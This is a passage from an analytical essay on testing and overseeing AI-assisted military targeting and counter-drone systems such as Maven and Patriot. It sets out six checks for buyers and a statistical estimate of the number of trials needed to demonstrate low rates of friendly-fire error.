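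Some people who work on these systems make much stronger claims. A member of the Maven team who had witnessed a friendly-fire killing in 2011 told Manson that "an algorithm would never have taken that shot," Kraus reports. Another blamed delays to Maven for a US drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. Stanley was more moderate, telling the conference that humans and machines both make mistakes and that each can catch some of the other's. Ukrainian Air Force spokesman Yurii Ihnat likewise argues that machine vision can reduce human error when fast drones leave little time to react, according to Defense Express' *Ukraine's Automated Turrets Using AI Have Shot Down russian Geran-5 Jet-Powered Drones*.

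Companies are building the kind of software this argument calls for. Honeywell's SAMURAI, for example, is designed to bring data from several counter-drone sensors into one interface (Oliverio, 2026, *Honeywell Aerospace’s counter-drone software unites data from multiple sensors into one*), but this does not show that crews using it misidentify fewer aircraft.

The best evidence for the argument is still the Vincennes's data tapes, and the Navy's later display experiments support it somewhat. Software also sometimes detects what people miss. During one live US raid, a Maven algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen.

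But finding more objects does not ensure that they are identified correctly. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 US raid in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that people had overlooked. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, the attack was a mistake even though Maven correctly detected the vehicle.

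Figures from Somalia neither support nor refute the claim that AI has reduced harm. In the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017, Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths, according to Bot Mutiny. In the two years after, it recorded 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. But the US government had loosened its rules for strikes there shortly before Maven arrived, and the number of strikes that Maven assisted is still classified, so outsiders cannot separate Maven's effect from that of the looser rules.

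Software that makes each strike more accurate can still lead to more wrongful deaths if it makes strikes easier to carry out. Strikes rose to 2.4 times their previous number, so deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58% just to keep total deaths the same.

Combining sensor data also requires working sensors and reliable links. The battery that shot down the Tornado was so poorly connected that software would have had little data to combine, and the Gettysburg's IFF set and data link were unreliable. Better software would probably have saved Flight 655, and it might have saved the Tornado if the battery had been properly connected. The F/A-18 is the hardest case to judge because investigators never fully explained the track.

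### Six checks, in order

A buyer or commander can investigate these claims before relying on a system, starting with the expected ratio of friends to enemies, which determines how low the error rate must be. The ratio should include civilians and describe the place and phase of the war in which the system will operate. Results from Kyiv are a poor guide to performance at an air base that shares its runway with airliners. If the buyer underestimates the ratio, the system can do well in tests, but a large share of its targets in the field can still be friendly or civilian.

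Testers should then run trials with conditions they have not disclosed to the developers or the crew, such as a friendly drone of an unfamiliar type, a dead transponder, a misaligned radar, or heavy snow. The U.S. Army's *Army-industry collaboration advances counter-UAS technology* describes a trial in which 17 companies tested their equipment over a week and a half against more than a dozen types of drone flying mock attacks. If every drone in a trial is an attacker, the trial cannot show whether the system would hold fire on a friendly drone. A brittle system will make many more errors when it first encounters a new condition, and will improve only after engineers adjust it.

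This kind of testing can be skipped when a weapon is rushed into service. In April 2026 an Army command completed a safety confirmation for Skyhammer, a British-built counter-drone weapon, in five days, according to the U.S. Army's *ATEC accelerates safety confirmation for Skyhammer c-UAS*. Five days may be enough to check that a launcher won't injure its crew, but it leaves little time to look for rare misidentifications.

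The crew and the machine also need testing together, with ordinary soldiers instead of the developers' experts. Testers can plant false targets among the real ones and record how many of each the crew approves. For software such as Maven, a false target might be a clinic that an old record lists as a barracks. The human check has failed if the crew approves nearly every false target, or rejects real and false ones at the same rate. Twenty paratroopers took part in the first operational test of the Bumblebee V2, according to C-UAS Hub's *U.S. Army paratroopers test Bumblebee V2 counter-drone system* (2026). A group of that size could reveal a confusing display, but it is too small to measure rare mistakes.

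Next, the buyer should establish what each mode and switch triggers, including what happens if nobody acts. According to Brookings, the Army's Patriot manual now lets crews engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, in which a person decides whether to fire. Crews typically use automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles. The protection for aircraft therefore depends on how the computer classifies them. It classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, so this rule alone would not have protected it.

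The version of learned software is in effect another setting, so the crew needs to know when it has changed. Testers can stop an exercise without warning and ask each operator what the next button will do. Wrong or conflicting answers indicate that the crew could repeat the mistake made with the F/A-18, when following an order to ready the launchers caused them to fire.

The fifth check is whether the sources of identity evidence are independent. A screen that combines ten inputs may hide the fact that eight come from one radar or one old database. Testers can corrupt one source and count how many others change with it. They should also disconnect all but one sensor and see whether the software's stated confidence falls. If several sources go wrong together, or the stated confidence does not fall, the system has less evidence than it appears to have.

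Finally, someone needs the authority to suspend a system's use, and forces need a way to keep fighting without it. When special operators in Somalia found early Maven software useless, they disconnected it. That would be much harder now. By March 2026 the US military was using Maven in every combatant command, according to *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). An official quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) said it had also replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems, so a commander who lost confidence in Maven might have few of them to go back to.

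A drill can test the arrangement by simulating a wrongful strike and timing how long it takes someone to order a stop. In the Gettysburg incident, the officer in charge of the watch took almost five minutes. The arrangement also fails if the unit can't do its job after stopping the software.

These checks have to continue after the purchase. Manson told NPR (2026) that people had claimed to her they could rein in AI's errors rather well, and that this claim "needs to be continually tested."

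### How many trials it takes

Suppose a buyer wants to show that a new system wrongly engages friends in fewer than 1 in 20,500 encounters, roughly Patriot's rate per friendly sortie in 2003. If the true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of getting through n trials without an error is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

For 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 5% when p is 1 in 20,500. Solving for n gives:

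n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The answer is about 61,000 trials. A system with a true error rate of 1 in 20,500 or worse would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all. If errors occur, the buyer needs more trials to support the same claim:

| Wrongful engagements during the trials | Trials needed to show fewer than 1 in 20,500 | Trials needed to show fewer than 1 in 205,000 |
|---|---|---|
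| 0 | 61,000 | 614,000 |
| 1 | 97,000 | 972,000 |
| 2 | 129,000 | 1,291,000 |

The buyer should choose one of these plans before testing begins, because a tester who keeps adding trials until the result looks good enough will pass bad systems more than 5% of the time. Matching Patriot's 2003 record is also a low standard, since the Army found that record unacceptable. The right-hand column, for an error rate ten times lower, is probably closer to what a buyer would want.

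Live tests can't supply enough trials. A team that flew a friendly jet past a battery 20 times every day would need more than eight years to complete 61,000 trials, and the software would change many times before the team finished. A large exercise with 1,000 flights and no errors would show only that the error rate was below about 1 in 330. Simulation has to provide most of the trials because a computer can run thousands of encounters overnight.

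The trials must also differ from one another. Simulating the same jet on the same route 61,000 times mostly tests one situation. The result applies only to the version tested, so the count must start again after retraining. Developers who repeatedly test new versions on the same simulated flights may tune the software to those flights, so testers need to keep some flights secret from them.

Crews cannot work through 61,000 encounters either, so simulation mainly tests the machine. If separate tests show that crews stop half of the machine's false targets, the machine alone would need an error rate below 1 in 10,250, and demonstrating that would take about 31,000 trials without an error. The estimate of half is probably too high, because crews who have just seen several planted errors are likely to be more alert than crews who have seen none for months.

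More seriously, a simulation contains only what its designers thought to include. In 2003 Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce Patriot's false tracks, even though soldiers regularly saw them. A designer might also leave out a power failure that triggers no cockpit warning, or a new watch crew that has not heard about a faulty IFF set.

Rare omissions can spoil the whole result. Let h be the share of real encounters that involve a condition missing from the simulation, e the error rate in those encounters, and s the error rate in all the others. Then:

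overall error rate = (1 − h) × s + h × e

A system could make no mistakes in the conditions that the simulation covers, so that s is zero, and still fail to meet the standard of 1 in 20,500. If one real encounter in 1,000 involves a condition missing from the simulation, and the system gets one in 20 of those encounters wrong, its overall error rate is 1 in 20,000.

Recorded radar data from ordinary flights can fill part of the gap. The recordings contain real interference, odd routes and broken transponders, and engineers can run the classifier on them without connecting it to a weapon. But they will not contain much jamming or combat, so the limited number of live trials is best used to look for conditions that the simulation lacks. Testers can use the simulator to predict each live result beforehand. If the predictions are often wrong, even 61,000 error-free simulated trials are weak evidence.
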